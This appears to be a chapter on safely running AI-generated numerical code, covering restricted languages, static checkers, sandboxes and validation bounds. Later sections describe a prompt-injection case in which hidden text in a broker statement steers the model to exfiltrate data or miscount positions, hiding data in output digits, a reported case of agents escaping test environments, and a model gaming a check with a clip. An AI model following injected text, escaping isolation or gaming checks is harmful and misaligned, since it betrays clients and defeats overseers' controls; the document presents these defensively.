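A program with no suspicious constants can still give a wrong result if it combines two sets of figures that don't belong together. Cho and colleagues encountered this with video, where a program might outline an object in one frame and apply the outline to distances measured in another. The two arrays have the right shape, so the calculation runs and gives a meaningless number. The researchers therefore store each array in a container that also records which frames it came from. When a program combines two containers, the container code compares the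 frame numbers and raises an error that names the mismatched ones.

The same idea carries over easily to financial data. If quantities and prices each came with a date and a currency, multiplying March quantities by April prices could raise an error instead of returning a plausible total. Engineers could do the same with units of measurement. The check happens while the program runs, so it isn't static inspection, but it also restricts what a program can do with its data. It covers only the recorded attributes, so it would not distinguish two prices with the same date and currency if one were a percentage of face value and the other an amount per share.

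### Languages with less in them

Developers can have the model write in a smaller language that lacks Python's dangerous features, instead of removing those features from Python. For example, a program can't delete a file if its language has no way of referring to files.

A calculator is the extreme case. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, list one among the 66 tools of their agent software, alongside a Python console and a sandboxed code executor. A calculator that accepts only expressions takes numbers, operators and brackets, and has no variables, imports or loops. For the broker's statement, the model would write:

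```
1250*102.35 + 400*58.20 + 3000*9.75
```

This expression gives no access to anything that could be stolen or deleted, and anyone can check it against the statement. But the model has to copy six numbers correctly, and do so again next month. Every figure in the expression is the kind of typed-in value that the previous rules were meant to exclude.

A formula language solves this by adding names for the columns of a table. In *From Residuals to Reasons* (Rezaei and Krishnan, 2026), a model writes formulas that correct the errors of a statistical prediction. In one example, the model proposed adding 0.5 times the product of two ingredients' concentrations to the predicted yield of a protein. The formulas can use arithmetic, comparisons, a few functions such as logarithms and square roots, and `where`, which chooses between two values according to a condition. They can't contain loops, imports,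 file access or references to themselves. The surrounding software applies the formula to each row.

In such a language, the value of one position could be:

```
where(is_bond, quantity*price/100, quantity*price)
```

The surrounding software would then add up the rows. The formula no longer contains any figures from the statement, and it shows the rule for bonds in a single line that a reader who knows the subject can easily check.

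Models seem to cope well with such restrictions. In Rezaei and Krishnan's experiments, 94.2% of the formulas were valid at the first attempt, meaning that they ran and returned usable numbers. Another 5.1% needed a second attempt because of a syntax error, and the remaining 0.7% had numerical problems, such as an infinite result. A valid formula could still be wrong, for example if it left out a necessary division of bond prices by 100.

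### Guaranteed termination and its price

Unlike Python, a language without loops or self-reference guarantees that every program finishes, because the interpreter evaluates each part of the formula once. This follows from the language, so nobody has to prove it for each new program.

A language that guarantees every program will finish may still need limits on the size of numbers or on running time, because some of those programs could take a very long time. For example, a calculator with exact whole numbers and a power operator accepts `9**9**9`, a seven-character expression whose result has about 370 million digits.

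A loop-free language can't express calculations that repeat a step until the result settles. An investor's rate of return over several irregular payments is a common example, since in general no formula gives it directly. A program can find the rate by starting with a range that must contain it, testing the midpoint, keeping the half that contains the answer and repeating. Fifty halvings shrink a range of width 1 to less than 10⁻¹⁵, so a loop with a fixed count of 50 is enough for any practical purpose. A language that allows only fixed-count loops can therefore handle much of ordinary numerical work and still guarantee that every program terminates.

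Lehmann's experiments give some idea of the price. Models could describe their networks in a small language in which every loop runs a fixed number of times, at most 256, and no loop may contain another. The language also has no branches that depend on the data, and it limits the total number of operations in each step, so a checker can calculate the maximum amount of work in advance. On levels of the games that the models had not seen, the four strongest models' results were:

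| Form of the program | Share of attempts solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Python | 97–100% |
| NumPy code with fixed-count loops and similar limits | 91% |
| Networks in the small language | 79% |

Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar language and its narrower set of operations, and less from the rules about loops. Lehmann cautions that the last two rows aren't directly comparable, because the NumPy version had more operations available and fewer limits on size, while the prompt for the small language included a much fuller example. Games also need more complex decisions than most valuations do. Still, a restricted form of Python is a natural compromise, because a model's training data includes a great deal of Python and none of a newly invented language.

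The software company Pydantic takes this approach with Monty, an interpreter for a subset of Python. Pydantic wrote it from scratch in the programming language Rust instead of switching off parts of the standard interpreter. The company argues that the usual method is backwards because it starts with full access and then tries to find and block every dangerous route. A program in Monty starts with no access to files, the network or the computer's settings, and it can affect the outside world only through functions that the developer has written and explicitly given it.

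For the portfolio, a developer might provide a single function, `read_positions`, that returns the lines of the current statement. The model could write the rest of the program using loops, conditions and its own functions. Before the program runs, Monty can also check that it passes values of the right types to the functions the developer provides.

The version that Pydantic announced supported functions and most everyday expressions but not classes, and it offered only a few standard libraries. `decimal` was not one of them, so the developer would also have had to provide exact arithmetic as a function. The company planned to add classes and more libraries but said that outside packages, which include NumPy and pandas, would probably never be available. The version did include `pathlib`, which the checker refused earlier. Allowing it makes sense here because the interpreter, not the import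 list, determines whether a path leads to a real file.

Monty has loops and functions, so its programs may never finish, and the interpreter limits time, memory and the depth of function calls. The functions that the developer provides are another weak point. If one of them sends e-mails, the language won't stop a program from using it to send the client's statement to the wrong person. Pydantic says that several people have tried to break out of Monty without success, but acknowledges that confidence in such a system takes time to build.

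### Why no checker can be perfect

A checker can always determine whether a program's text contains a certain import. People also want to know how the program will behave, but no checker can always determine that for a general language like Python. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a certain property and others don't, and the property concerns what programs compute, no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

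The proof builds on Turing's result that no general method can determine whether a program will stop. Suppose somebody had a checker that could always tell whether a program values every statement correctly. Take any program Q and place it in front of a valuation program that is known to be right:

```python
def combined(statement):
    run(Q)
    return correct_value(statement)
```

If Q stops, the combined program returns the right total for every statement, and if Q never stops, it returns nothing. The checker's result for the combined program would therefore show whether Q stops. Q could be any program, and Turing proved that no checker can determine whether every program stops, so this checker can't exist. The same argument rules out a checker that detects whether a program sends a file away, if we replace the valuation with a line that sends the file and choose a Q that only calculates.

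The theorem rules out a checker that is always right, but it allows one that sometimes returns "unknown". An allowlist in effect rejects every program in that category, including some harmless ones, like the one that used `pathlib` to read a statement. The theorem also doesn't fully apply to small languages. In a language without loops or self-reference, every program stops.

In practice, checkers fall well short of even this theoretical limit. Trooskens and colleagues built a system for business workflows with a gate that scans generated code for five known types of weakness, such as places where outside text could end up as part of a command. They tested the gate on 20 vulnerable programs and 20 harmless ones. It caught 15 of the vulnerable programs (75%) and raised no false alarms, so 35 of its 40 verdicts were right, which is the 87.5% accuracy reported in their summary.

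Both figures are rough because so few programs were tested. If the 40 programs are a fair sample, the results are compatible with a true detection rate of about 51% to 91% and a false alarm rate of up to about 14%. Even at a detection rate of 75%, one vulnerable program in four gets through. That reduction is worthwhile if vulnerable programs are rare and mostly accidental, but it does little to stop someone who can keep trying until a program passes.

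For numerical work, the more important gap is that the gate doesn't detect wrong results. In the same study, all 400 programs for one set of tasks passed the syntax checks and ran without failing, but sixteen gave wrong outputs. The researchers found these errors only by comparing the outputs with correct ones. Fischer and colleagues similarly point out that a chart script that plots the wrong column easily passes a static check. The rules cover only what a program may contain, and they allow either column.

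### Restricting Python from the inside

People who deliberately look for a way around the rules are harder to guard against than the programs discussed so far, which are harmful or wrong by accident, or new to the checker. Python's developers have faced this problem twice.

Early versions of Python included `rexec`, a module for running untrusted code with reduced abilities. The developers disabled it in version 2.3 (2003) because it had security holes that they couldn't readily fix. Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, later spent about three years on a similar project called pysandbox. In 2013 he declared it broken by design. Python gives programs so many ways to inspect their own runtime environment that people kept finding new ways to escape the sandbox, and each protection he added made ordinary code harder to write. He concluded that the sandbox has to enclose the interpreter, not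 run inside it.

People have since bypassed many other filters of this type, because the program and the restrictions share one interpreter, which was designed to give programs access to nearly everything. SeqMaestro's rule against double underscores blocks some of the known ways around a filter. Wang and colleagues go further and place an intermediary between the generated program and the database software, so that the program can't reach the software's internals. Such measures make a bypass harder, but nobody can show that they cover every possible one.

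Most people who build these checkers don't claim that they stop deliberate attacks. Saveliev and colleagues write that their three checks make accidental or casual misuse difficult, but that only isolating the whole process will stop a patient adversary. They haven't built that isolation. Lehmann says he designed his rules for a model that might break them by accident but isn't trying to, though he still runs the code in a separate process.

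I find this defence of static inspection convincing, provided that isolation is in place behind it. Most programs a model writes for a client are not attacks, and a checker that refuses an unnecessary library or points out a copied price deals with problems that do come up. Isolation can't catch all of these problems. It would stop the portfolio program from overwriting the client's files but not from using the fallback price of 9.75, because using a wrong price doesn't require any access that isolation blocks.

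## Running the program in isolation

Even if dangerous code gets through the inspection, the program can do little harm if it runs in a sandbox with no access to the client's other files, saved passwords or network connection.

### The barriers and what they depend on

Every sandbox relies on some software being free of faults. This usually includes the kernel, the central part of the operating system, which controls the disk, the memory and the network. To open a file, an ordinary program has to make a system call, which is a request that the kernel can refuse.

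The simplest sandbox is a separate process (a running program with its own memory) under a user account with few rights. On Linux, a filter called seccomp can also block whole kinds of system call, such as those that open network connections. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines seccomp with Landlock, a Linux feature that limits a process to listed folders and network ports. The kernel enforces the rules known in advance, and a small supervising program checks the rest, such as whether a connection goes to a permitted address. All ten tests of permitted and forbidden actions gave the intended results. But the isolation fails if the kernel or the supervisor has a serious fault, and Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine for computers shared by hostile customers.

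A container packages a program with its libraries and gives it its own view of files, processes and network. It resembles a separate computer, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel. Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, examine seven flaws from 2022 to 2024 that let programs escape from containers. Some were in the kernel and one was in runc, the software that starts the containers, so both have to be free of faults. (Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which develops a competing product.)

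Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host's kernel. As *Mewz* (2024) explains, this second kernel runs in user space, where ordinary programs run, and intercepts the program's system calls. It still relies on the host's kernel for some operations. An attacker would therefore normally need one fault in gVisor and another in the host's kernel. Intercepting calls slows programs that make many of them, but pure arithmetic makes hardly any.

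A virtual machine gives the program its own kernel, so a program that compromises that kernel is still confined to the virtual machine. Amazon's Firecracker creates very small virtual machines. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, their only devices are a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard, which gives an attacker fewer devices to exploit. The isolation depends on Firecracker, the processor and KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. Moore and Zenla include the whole host kernel in this list, because KVM is built into it.

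WebAssembly is an instruction set for a virtual machine. A runtime such as Wasmtime translates a program's WebAssembly instructions for the real processor, confines the program to its own memory and lets it call only the functions the developer supplies. This isolation depends on the runtime, including its translator, being free of faults. Running Python this way requires a WebAssembly version of the Python interpreter.

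Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, can run in a browser page. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* proposes sending generated programs to the user's browser instead of running them on the company's server. A harmful program then affects only that user's page, provided the browser has no faults. But web pages can use the network, and NVIDIA's example downloads a charting library. Unless the page's security settings forbid outside connections, a program could send the data it is processing to an outside server.

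Isolation has also failed in practice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* (December 2026) reports that both companies have disclosed cases of AI agents leaving their test environments and hacking other systems.

### Start-up time

A restricted process starts fastest. In Wang and Zheng's test, a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in a restricted process, 5 more than without the sandbox. It took about 44 times as long in Docker, the best-known container software.

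Published times for the heavier barriers differ widely because people measure different things. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) timed nearly empty systems from launch to exit. Moore and Zenla timed the start of a complete container. *Monty*, Pydantic's product page for the restricted Python interpreter from the previous section, gives the time to get a sandbox and compute 1 + 1 in it.

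| Sandbox | Launch to exit, 2021 | Complete container, 2025 | Pydantic's own figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | 100 ms | 572 ms | 195 ms |
| gVisor | 190 ms | 684 ms | |
| Firecracker | 350 ms | 2,422 ms | |
| WebAssembly (Wasmtime) | | | 16 ms |
| Pyodide, outside a browser | | | 2,700 ms |
| Monty | | | 0.8 ms |

The two independent columns agree on the order but differ by a factor of four to seven. Firecracker's reported start-up time depends heavily on what is measured. AWS gives a figure below 125 ms, but *A Fresh Look* objects that Firecracker's developers left out everything before the kernel launched and after it reached a certain point. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) measured 700 to 1,300 ms inside the software that companies use to manage such virtual machines. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues, 2025)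 reports about 95 ms, but with unikernels, which contain only the parts of an operating system that one program needs.

Monty's start-up time of 0.8 ms comes from its developer, Pydantic. The comparison favours Monty because it takes a sandbox from a pool that is already running, while its rivals start from nothing. Preparation would help the rivals too. Fiasco and colleagues cut Firecracker's start-up time to about 30 ms by configuring the virtual machines in advance. Pydantic's figures for two rivals look reasonable, though. Its Docker time lies between the independent measurements, and its 16 ms for WebAssembly is within the 5.6 to 188 ms that Fiasco and colleagues measured. Their slowest case was an image-processing program, because Wasmtime had to translate much more code before the program could start.

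Numerical programs often spend longer loading libraries than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container that needed three large libraries, including pandas. It took 17.4 seconds to get ready, mostly because it had to download them. With the libraries already installed and compiled, importing a single one still took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds. Restoring a snapshot of the sandbox's memory, saved after the import, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

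The start-up delay matters most for an agent that runs dozens of short programs a minute. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), start-up times differed more than a hundredfold between the fastest and slowest environments, but on a heavier workload the same two differed by a factor of only about 1.9. A client who values one portfolio a month can ignore the difference and choose the stronger isolation.

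### Settings for numerical work

Choosing a barrier still leaves open what to let through it. This command runs the portfolio program in a Docker container with settings that suit a valuation (the long hash is shortened):

```
docker run --rm --network none --read-only \
  --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL \
  --memory 512m --memory-swap 512m --pids-limit 64 \
  --volume /jobs/17:/job:ro \
  --env PYTHONHASHSEED=0 --env OMP_NUM_THREADS=1 \
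  valuation@sha256:4f1c... \
  timeout -s KILL 30 python /job/program.py
```

Some settings protect the host and the client's data, some make the result reproducible, and several do both:

| Setting | Protection | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| No network | The program can't send the statement away | It can't fetch today's prices |
| No credentials | It can't log in anywhere as the client | |
| Read-only inputs | It can't alter the statement | The next run reads the same file |
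| Limits on time, memory and output | It can't exhaust the machine | |
| Pinned library versions | No unexpected update can bring in harmful code | The libraries calculate the same way next year |
| Fixed seeds | | Simulations repeat exactly |
| Fresh environment for each run | It can't read what another client's run left behind | Leftover files can't change the result |

Docker doesn't pass the host's saved passwords or settings to a container unless the command includes them. The hash identifies one exact image (the stored package of Python and its libraries), so an update can't change the versions the program uses.

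A time limit can make results less reproducible. With a 30-second limit, a program that takes 29 seconds on one machine may take 31 on another and fail, so the limit should be well above the normal running time. Docker has no option to limit how much a program prints, so the software that receives the output has to do it. That software should reject output that is too long instead of cutting it off, because a total of 180467.50 cut after five characters becomes 18046, which is wrong but raises no error.

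Seeds are easy to miss because there are several. Python changes the order in which it goes through a set of words from one run to the next, which can change the last digits of a floating-point sum. Setting `PYTHONHASHSEED=0` prevents this. The random number generators in Python and NumPy have their own seeds, which the program has to set. A fixed seed makes a simulation repeatable but no more accurate, so it is worth trying several seeds once to see how much the estimate varies. Setting `OMP_NUM_THREADS=1` stops many numerical libraries from splitting a sum among processor cores, which could also change its last digits. Fischer and colleagues also fix the number of threads in their research assistant, but they do so to save processor time.

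Without a network, a program can't install a missing library. Sivaraman and colleagues found that agents imported further packages after their first step in 30.8% of 6,833 sessions. An image for data analysis should therefore contain common packages from the start. If there is already an import allowlist, the developer can also use it to choose what to install.

### A judge for competition programs

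Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-CodeTest*, describe a sandbox in enough detail to show how such controls fit together. They needed to run large numbers of solutions to programming-contest problems, to produce test results for training a model. Their sandbox, called Judge, restricts each program in several ways:

- Files: it makes the whole file system read-only except for the program's working folder.
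- Network: it places the program in a separate network space with no connection to anything.
- Rights: it switches from the administrator's account to one without privileges, and refuses to run the program if the switch fails.
- Resources: it limits processor time and memory, and allows at most 64 MB per file and 256 MB of stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls.
- System calls: it stops the program at each call and compares the call with an allowlist. A forbidden call ends the program.

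Judge also watches for crashes and excessive memory use during the run.

The allowlist permits 78 system calls for C and C++ but 312 for Python, whose interpreter needs many more. Linux has fewer than 400 on an ordinary PC, so a Python program can still make most of them, and a flaw in any one could let it escape isolation. For Python, the file and network restrictions matter more than the allowlist.

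An accountant would need to change this setup to keep inputs and temporary files in separate folders, because a program could overwrite a broker's statement stored in the working folder. Making a file read-only also doesn't hide it. A program in Judge may be able to read other files on the machine and print their contents, so only the necessary files should go into the sandbox. These restrictions protect the machine, but they don't make a valuation reproducible because they don't fix library versions or random seeds.

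Fu and colleagues compared Judge with Firejail, a widely used sandbox, on the same 8,234 Python solutions. With Judge, 7,058 solutions passed and the run took 902 seconds. With Firejail, 6,851 passed and the run took 1,006 seconds. With 100 tests per problem, Judge took 44.6% less time than Firejail. The 207 extra passes show that the same program can pass in one sandbox and fail in another, so a failed run does not always mean the code is wrong. One possible reason is that a slower sandbox pushes correct programs over the time limit.

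### From a line in a statement to a line of code

The client's software extracts all the text from the broker's statement, including a line hidden in white type, and adds it to the prompt below the client's request. The model receives the prompt as one sequence of tokens, in which nothing reliably separates the client's instructions from the broker's data. If the model follows the hidden line, the program it writes will contain an extra step, and the software will run that step along with the rest. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

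The sandbox can't tell which lines of the program came from the client's request, but its settings limit what the extra step can do:

| What the hidden line asks for | What limits the harm |
|---|---|
| Send the statement to an outside address | No network |
| Collect passwords or other clients' statements | No credentials, and a fresh environment with only this statement |
| Change the statement to hide the evidence | Read-only inputs |
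| Run for ever or fill the disk | Limits on time and storage |
| Count position C twice | Nothing: the program returns 209,717.50 |

The last request uses only the data and arithmetic that any valuation needs, so even a perfectly isolated program can carry it out and return a wrong number.

Wang and Zheng, following Willison, consider the danger greatest when one process has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can communicate with the outside. They suggest splitting such work into stages with different permissions. To value foreign shares, for example, one program could download exchange rates without access to the statement, and a second, with no network access, could use them to value the shares on the statement. A hostile website couldn't obtain the statement, but it could still supply a false exchange rate, which the second program would rely on.

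Another defence is to keep the hostile text away from the model. In the wildlife example, Pawlak and colleagues showed the model only a description of the columns. An instruction hidden in a row would not have entered the prompt, and the program would have treated it as ordinary data. This protection depends on who writes the description, since hostile text in a column name would still reach the model.

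### What a run reveals

Inspection covers the program's text, but many errors depend on the data. Only a run shows that a file is missing, that a column in the statement is called "Qty" instead of "Quantity", or that a calculation divides by zero on this month's figures. It also shows how long the program takes and what number it returns.

Fischer and colleagues make this difference visible by labelling every piece of generated code with the strongest check it has passed:

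| Label | Language | What the check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Executed | Python | The program ran in the sandbox without an error |
| Compiled | C++ | The syntax is valid and the types of the values fit together |
| Linted | R | The text is valid R and passes a check for suspicious patterns |

Without the label, a user might assume that an R script had been run when it hadn't. The language alone determines the check. Fischer and colleagues didn't want the model to decide whether its code needed a sandbox, because it might choose whatever took the least effort. They also apply the sandbox from the first import onwards, because importing a module runs code.

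Even the label "executed" covers only the lines that ran. The ten-line program from the previous section would get this label on the invented statement, but that statement has no missing prices, so the line with the fallback price of 9.75 would never run. Static inspection flagged that line without needing a statement with a missing price.

The label also does not mean that the result is right. Fischer and colleagues warn that a script can run without errors and still use the wrong variable, formula or unit. They return charts with the code because people notice an upside-down trend at a glance. Mistakes are much harder to notice in a single total.

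### Results as a way out

A program without network access can still hide data in the results it has to return. It could put a client's account number in the text of a report, or encode part of the number in the last digits of a figure. This matters if someone other than the client sees the result, or if the result goes to a model that can use the network.

A strict output format reduces how much data can leak. A positive total below one billion with two decimals has about 10¹¹ possible values, so it can carry at most 37 bits, less than five characters of ordinary text. A megabyte of free text can hold thousands of statements like the invented one. Returning only a number also prevents hostile text in a position's name from reaching the model again through the program's output. The format does not catch a wrong total, because 209,717.50 fits it as well as 180,467.50 does.

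## Bounds on what goes in and what comes out

If the client's previous statement came to 176,300.00, the total of 209,717.50, which counts position C twice, would be a rise of 19% in one month, and most people would check it before relying on it. A bound is a limit, set before the run, that automates this check. The software rejects any input or output outside the limit or sends it to a person for review.

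A bound can show that a figure is implausible, but not that it is wrong. For example, 19% growth in a portfolio may look implausible but be correct if the client paid in new money. Reconciliation compares a figure with a value known to be correct, such as a printed total, so any difference needs an explanation. Bounds are weaker evidence, but they can be used even when the correct value is unknown.

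### Kinds of bound

| Kind | Example for the broker's statement | An error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Type and unit | Every price is a number in the same currency | A price in yen among prices in dollars |
| Missing or infinite value | Every position has a quantity and a price | A blank price that the program would count as zero |
| Fixed range | Every price is above zero | A dash that the software read as a minus sign |
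| Ratio between fields | A bond's value is between 0.2 and 2 times its face value | The bond from an earlier example, at 98.5 times its face value |
| Change since the last period | The total is within 10% of last month's | A position that the program left out |

Missing values need some care in code. Python's floating-point numbers include a special value called NaN ("not a number"), which stands for an undefined result. NaN is neither smaller nor larger than any number, so it gets past the first of these two tests:

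```python
if total < low or total > high:      # NaN passes
    send_to_person(total)

if not (low <= total <= high):       # NaN goes to a person
    send_to_person(total)
```

The `decimal` library is safer here because it raises an error when a program tests whether NaN is smaller or larger than a number. But the portfolio program, which stops at a price of "n/a", would accept "NaN" as a price and return NaN as the total.

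### Edit rules in official statistics

Statistical offices faced this problem long before language models existed. A census brings in huge numbers of forms, some with impossible or unlikely answers, and the office has no list of correct answers to compare them with. It therefore checks the forms with edit rules, which are bounds on single answers or on combinations of answers. Fellegi and Holt set out a systematic method in a 1976 article, which the United Nations' *Statistical Data Editing* (1994) reprints in full. One of their examples requires the number of children to be below 20, and another requires anybody under 15 to be single. A third requires an industry's production divided by the hours worked to lie between two fixed numbers.

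Fellegi and Holt showed that any rule for checking data values, however complicated, can be broken into separate statements that a certain combination of values is not allowed. Staff can therefore add or remove one statement without reprogramming the rest.

If the surrounding software keeps the bounds in a separate list, the model can't change them when it writes the program. Someone who knows how brokers quote bonds can also review the list without reading any code.

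*Validation levels* (Morente-Oria, 2025) sorts checks by how much other information they need. The lowest level covers the file's format and missing data. The next compares figures within one file, for instance to check that women make up half the population, give or take 10%. Checks above that compare the figures with earlier data, with a suggested limit of a 10% change from the previous period. The remaining levels compare data from separate sources or organisations, which is closer to reconciliation.

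### Choosing the limit

For the invented statement, three possible limits on the monthly change would give these results:

| Result | Total | Change | 2% limit | 10% limit | 25% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 180,467.50 | +2.4% | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Correct, after the client pays for 300 more units of A | 211,172.50 | +19.8% | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| Wrong: dropped carry | 179,467.50 | +1.8% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
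| Wrong: position C missing | 151,217.50 | −14.2% | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| Wrong: position C counted twice | 209,717.50 | +19.0% | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| Wrong: position A at the fallback price of 9.75 | 64,717.50 | −63.3% | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Wrong: bond price not divided by 100 | 1,165,467.50 | +561% | Flag | Flag | Flag |

The 2% limit flags the correct total but passes a wrong one. No limit on the change can catch the doubled position without also flagging the real purchase, because the purchase moved the total slightly further. Choosing a better comparison can do more than adjusting the limit. For example, subtracting the 30,705.00 that the client paid in before comparing the totals leaves a rise of 2.4%.

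The number of false alarms depends on how much correct totals vary. Suppose the monthly changes follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 4%. A 5% limit then flags about 21% of correct totals, and a 10% limit flags about 1.2%. A firm with 1,000 such portfolios would have to investigate roughly 211 false alarms a month with the 5% limit and 12 with the 10% limit. Real markets produce large movements more often than this distribution implies, and a crash would push many portfolios past the limit in the same month.

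Most alarms can be false even when the bound works well, because most totals are correct. If a share *p* of totals is wrong, and the bound flags a share *d* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the correct ones, the share of alarms that point to a real error is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 2% of totals are wrong, and a check catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of correct totals, only about one alarm in four is real. Similarly, Statistics Canada reports in its 2009 quality guidelines that often only 20–30% of warnings from edit rules that flag suspicious answers point to true errors.

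Loosening a limit doesn't necessarily improve that share much. In *A Generic Tool To Assess Impact Of Changing Edit Rules*, Silva, Bucknall and colleagues tested looser rules on a British business survey. They had the original forms from an earlier year and the versions staff had corrected, so they could count the errors each set of rules would have missed.

The existing rules flagged 606 of 1,712 forms from caterers. Loosening three rules reduced this to 548, but the new rules missed 136 wrong entries that the old ones had caught. The share of flagged entries that were wrong rose only from 32.2% to 33.8%. The missed errors would have shifted the survey's estimates by at most 0.65%. An error of that size may be acceptable for a national statistic, but 0.65% of the client's total is about 1,173.

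The method assumes that the corrected forms contain no remaining errors. With that caveat, the client could use it too, by running each candidate limit over a year of old statements with known totals and counting the false alarms. Adding deliberate mistakes, like those in the table, would show which mistakes each limit misses.

### Refusing, asking a person or clipping

*Data editing and validation of input data* (2019), a standard of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, distinguishes hard rules from soft ones. A value that breaks a hard rule is an error, while one that breaks a soft rule only needs a closer look. For the statement, a negative price or a missing quantity should stop the calculation. A 12% change in the total should go to a person, who can check whether the client bought or sold anything.

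Because most alarms may be false, it helps to show reviewers the figure that triggered the alarm next to last month's, so they don't have to search.

The third option is clipping, in which the software replaces a value outside the range with the nearest limit and continues. With a 10% limit, the portfolio total must lie between 158,670.00 and 193,930.00. When the program fails to divide the bond price by 100, it returns a total of 1,165,467.50, which clipping changes to 193,930.00. The correct total with the bond is 190,317.50, so the clipped figure looks reasonable because it is less than 2% too high. But it is only the upper limit of the range, and the program still contains the mistake.

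The damage can also grow over time. If the software stores the clipped total and compares next month's result with it, the upper limit rises to 213,323.00, and to 234,655.30 the month after. The client would see the portfolio grow by exactly 10% a month, regardless of how its actual value had changed.

Clipping makes more sense when the value only adjusts an estimate. Rezaei and Krishnan, whose formulas correct statistical predictions, clip results outside the permitted range and log a warning, so that one extreme correction can't ruin a prediction. An infinite or undefined result instead sends the formula back to the model for another attempt, and a result of the wrong type leads to rejection.

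Statistical offices also alter suspicious data, but under conditions that a valuation rarely meets. Fellegi and Holt recommend going back to the original form or the respondent where possible, to avoid "manufacturing" data. Otherwise, they have a computer change the fewest answers needed for the form to satisfy every rule. Some wrong guesses about individual forms are tolerable in a census because its published figures describe large groups, but the client needs the value of one particular portfolio.

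People who face too many hard rules may stop trying to be accurate. The FAO standard warns that respondents to electronic questionnaires eventually learn to enter whatever the form accepts. Likewise, a model that is given the permitted range might just add `min(total, 193930)` to its program, so it seems safer to tell it which field failed but not the limit.

### Bounds attached to a formula

A limit on the portfolio total does not apply to loans or options, which need their own bounds. *VerifiQuant*, from November 2026, packages each financial formula with its bounds in a "contract". The contract also specifies when the formula applies, which inputs it needs and the type of each. It includes the Python code for the calculation and a list of conventions that a question might leave unspecified.

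In the loan contract, the annual interest rate must be a decimal fraction below 1. If a user enters 6 for 6%, the bound stops the calculation. An entry of 0.5 satisfies the bound but could mean 50% or half a percent, so the contract lists this as an ambiguity the user has to resolve.

A question goes through these steps:

1. A keyword search finds up to four contracts, and the model picks one. If none fits, the system declines.
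2. If the user has named only a broad goal, such as finding out whether a project is worthwhile, the system asks which measure they want.
3. The model copies values from the question into the contract's inputs. Ordinary code requests any required input that is missing.
4. Ordinary code checks the bounds and names any that the inputs violate.
5. The model looks for conventions that the question leaves open, such as whether payments fall at the start or end of a period. The system asks about those that change the calculation and adds a warning about those that affect only the interpretation.
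6. The contract's own code calculates the answer.

The system records which contract it chose, which values it used and where it stopped. In an early test, the checks in steps 3 and 4 added 0.2 seconds to a process that took 6.6 seconds, while the ambiguity check, which needs another call to the model, nearly doubled the time.

### Questions with and without a valid answer

The researchers compared this design with simpler ones, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 250 ordinary financial questions and 80 altered ones meant to have no valid numerical answer. An answer to an ordinary question counted as correct if it came within 1%.

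| System | Correct | Silent wrong answer | No number | Number given on the 80 altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model calculates | 77.6% | 18.0% | 4.4% | |
| Model writes a program | 91.2% | 7.2% | 1.6% | |
| Program, with reference formulas | 96.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| The same, with the checks described in the prompt | 92.0% | 0.9% | 7.1% | 27.5% |
| *VerifiQuant* | 81.2% | 2.8% | 16.0% | 10.4% |

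The reference formulas came from the same four contracts that VerifiQuant's search had found. With these formulas, the program-writing model did very well on ordinary questions, and VerifiQuant had no advantage there. VerifiQuant left 16% of the questions unanswered, and the answers it gave were wrong about as often as those of the simpler system.

The altered questions show what an ordinary accuracy test misses. The researchers took questions with known answers and changed them in one of four ways, with 20 questions for each. The figures show how often each system still gave a number:

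| Change to the question | Reference formulas | Checks in the prompt | VerifiQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value outside the contract's bounds | 90% | 30% | 8.3% |
| A necessary convention left open | 95% | 80% | 21.7% |
| A required input removed | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| A request outside the task | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |

Missing inputs and absurd requests are easy to notice, and a good prompt is enough to catch them. VerifiQuant's 10% for missing inputs comes from two questions that the researchers mislabelled. Both omitted the number of shares, but the contract sets a default of 100, so using it was correct. Without these two questions, VerifiQuant's overall rate falls to 8.1%.

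In one of the out-of-bounds questions, the researchers changed a stock's opening price from $150 to $2.50 and left the closing price at $165. The systems that only wrote programs reported a weekly gain of 6,500%, even when the prompt described the checks in general terms. The contract flags any price change above 200%, so VerifiQuant stopped every time.

Repeated sampling would have been a poor substitute for these checks. The researchers sampled five answers to each ordinary question and accepted an answer only when enough of them agreed. When this method answered as many questions as VerifiQuant, 92.4% of its answers were right, compared with 96.7% for VerifiQuant. All five answers agreed on 210 of the 250 questions, so there was rarely any disagreement to signal a possible error.

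### Separate steps or executed checks

Unlike the prompted system, VerifiQuant makes its decisions one at a time and runs checks and formulas as code. Two further experiments separated the effects of these differences. In the first, the model went through the same steps in separate calls but judged everything itself from the general description. It gave a number on 15.8% of the altered questions, but answered only 67.1% of the ordinary ones. In the second, the model also received the contract's bounds and conventions as text. It then gave a number on 8.8% of the altered questions and answered 74.8% of the ordinary ones.

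That 8.8% is statistically indistinguishable from VerifiQuant's 10.4%, so the reduction in unjustified numbers came from deciding step by step with specific bounds at hand. Running the checks as code added nothing measurable. Code did help on ordinary questions, where VerifiQuant answered 84.0%. Most of the difference came from some of the model's own programs failing to run, while the contracts contained code the developers had already tested.

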